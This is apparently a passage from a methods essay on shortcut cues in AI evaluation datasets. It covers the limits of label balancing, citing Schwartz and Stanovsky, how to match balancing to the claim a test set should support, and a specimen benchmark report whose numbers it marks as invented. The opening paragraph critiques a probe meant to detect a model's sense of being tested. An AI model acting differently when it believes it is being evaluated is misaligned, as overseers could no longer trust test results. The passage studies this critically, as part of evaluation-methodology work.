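The improvement doesn't show that the new probe detects a sense of being tested. Part of it comes from an easier test, because the new probe was trained on examples of all four groups, while the old probe's training data lacked two of them. The opening line of a casual dialogue also gives a reader little reason to suspect a test, so a probe that labels every such line correctly may have learned to recognise MuTual's style. It would help to test the probe on evaluation prompts from a conversational source that wasn't in its training data, and to run a bag-of-words baseline on the same four groups.

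The rewriting model also mistakenly added answers to some of the requests. With those answers left in, the original probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions "evaluation", compared with 94–95% after they were removed.

### Is it possible to remove every cue?

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can solve the problem. They give a toy dataset with four training texts:

- positive: "very good", "not bad"
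- negative: "very bad", "not good"

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts sentiment. But a model can still memorise word pairs, and may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs too would mean, in this dataset, adding each text again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious cues and keep enough useful signal.

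They also describe an arms race in which researchers filter datasets more aggressively, but larger models soon solve them. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which its makers had filtered adversarially, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two.

Their other objection is that balancing can remove useful default assumptions, such as who is president. A model can't learn these from data in which they hold only half the time. They make an exception for social stereotypes, because there is good reason to keep models from learning them. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious cues and can improve generalisation.

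The objection about lost knowledge applies mainly to training data. Balancing a test set takes no knowledge away from a model that doesn't train on it. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend putting more effort into large test sets and less into large training sets.

The claim a test set is meant to support determines which features need to be balanced. Suppose the claim is that a model can tell whether a user authorised an AI agent to delete a file. The makers should balance the type of file, the length and format of the prompt, and words such as *delete* across authorised and unauthorised cases, but not the wording of the authorisation, which is the evidence the model is supposed to use.

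This makes the task manageable, but the makers can still overlook a cue. Balancing also makes unusual cases much more common than they are in practice, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model will make mistakes in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires a separate, unbalanced sample of real requests.

### A specimen report

The following report describes an imaginary benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. **All of its numbers are invented.**

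| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The model can judge whether a request is harmful. |
| Data | 1,200 prompts, 600 harmful and 600 harmless, in 400 groups of three variants with the same label |
| Text shown | The user's prompt only, which is also all that the evaluated model receives |
| Features | TF-IDF on single words found in at least two training prompts, with the vocabulary taken from the training data |
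| Classifier | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C = 1, fixed in advance |
| Split | Five folds, with all variants of a prompt in the same fold |
| Baseline score | Accuracy 80% (95% interval 77–83%, from resampling whole groups); AUROC 0.88 (0.85–0.91) |
| Score with bigrams added | Accuracy 82% |
| Null | 999 shuffles of the labels between groups: mean accuracy 50%, highest 56%, p = 0.001 |
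| Length baseline | AUROC 0.61 |
| Top words, harmful | *untraceable*, *poison*, *bypass*: relevant to harm, but each also has harmless uses |
| Top words, harmless | *recipe*: partly relevant; *choices*: a shortcut, since it occurs only in prompts from one quiz dataset |
| Baseline without the quiz dataset's words | Accuracy 76% |
| Order-dependent share | 12 of 1,200 prompts (1%) have a partner with the same words and the opposite label. In a random sample of 200, readers judged that the label depended on word order in 18 (9%, interval 5–13%). |
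| Evaluated model | Accuracy 94% (1,128 of 1,200), with no training on these labels |
| Residual accuracy | 75% (180 of the 240 prompts that the baseline gets wrong; interval 69–81%) |
| Gains and losses | The model alone is right on 180 prompts (15%), and the baseline alone on 12 (1%). |
| Label check | Two people read the 240 prompts that the baseline gets wrong and found 12 wrong labels (5%). |
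| Claim still supported | The model separates harmful from harmless requests in this collection, including most of those that the word baseline gets wrong. |
| Claims not supported | The model can judge requests whose harm depends on who did what to whom (too few items), or requests from other sources (not tested). |
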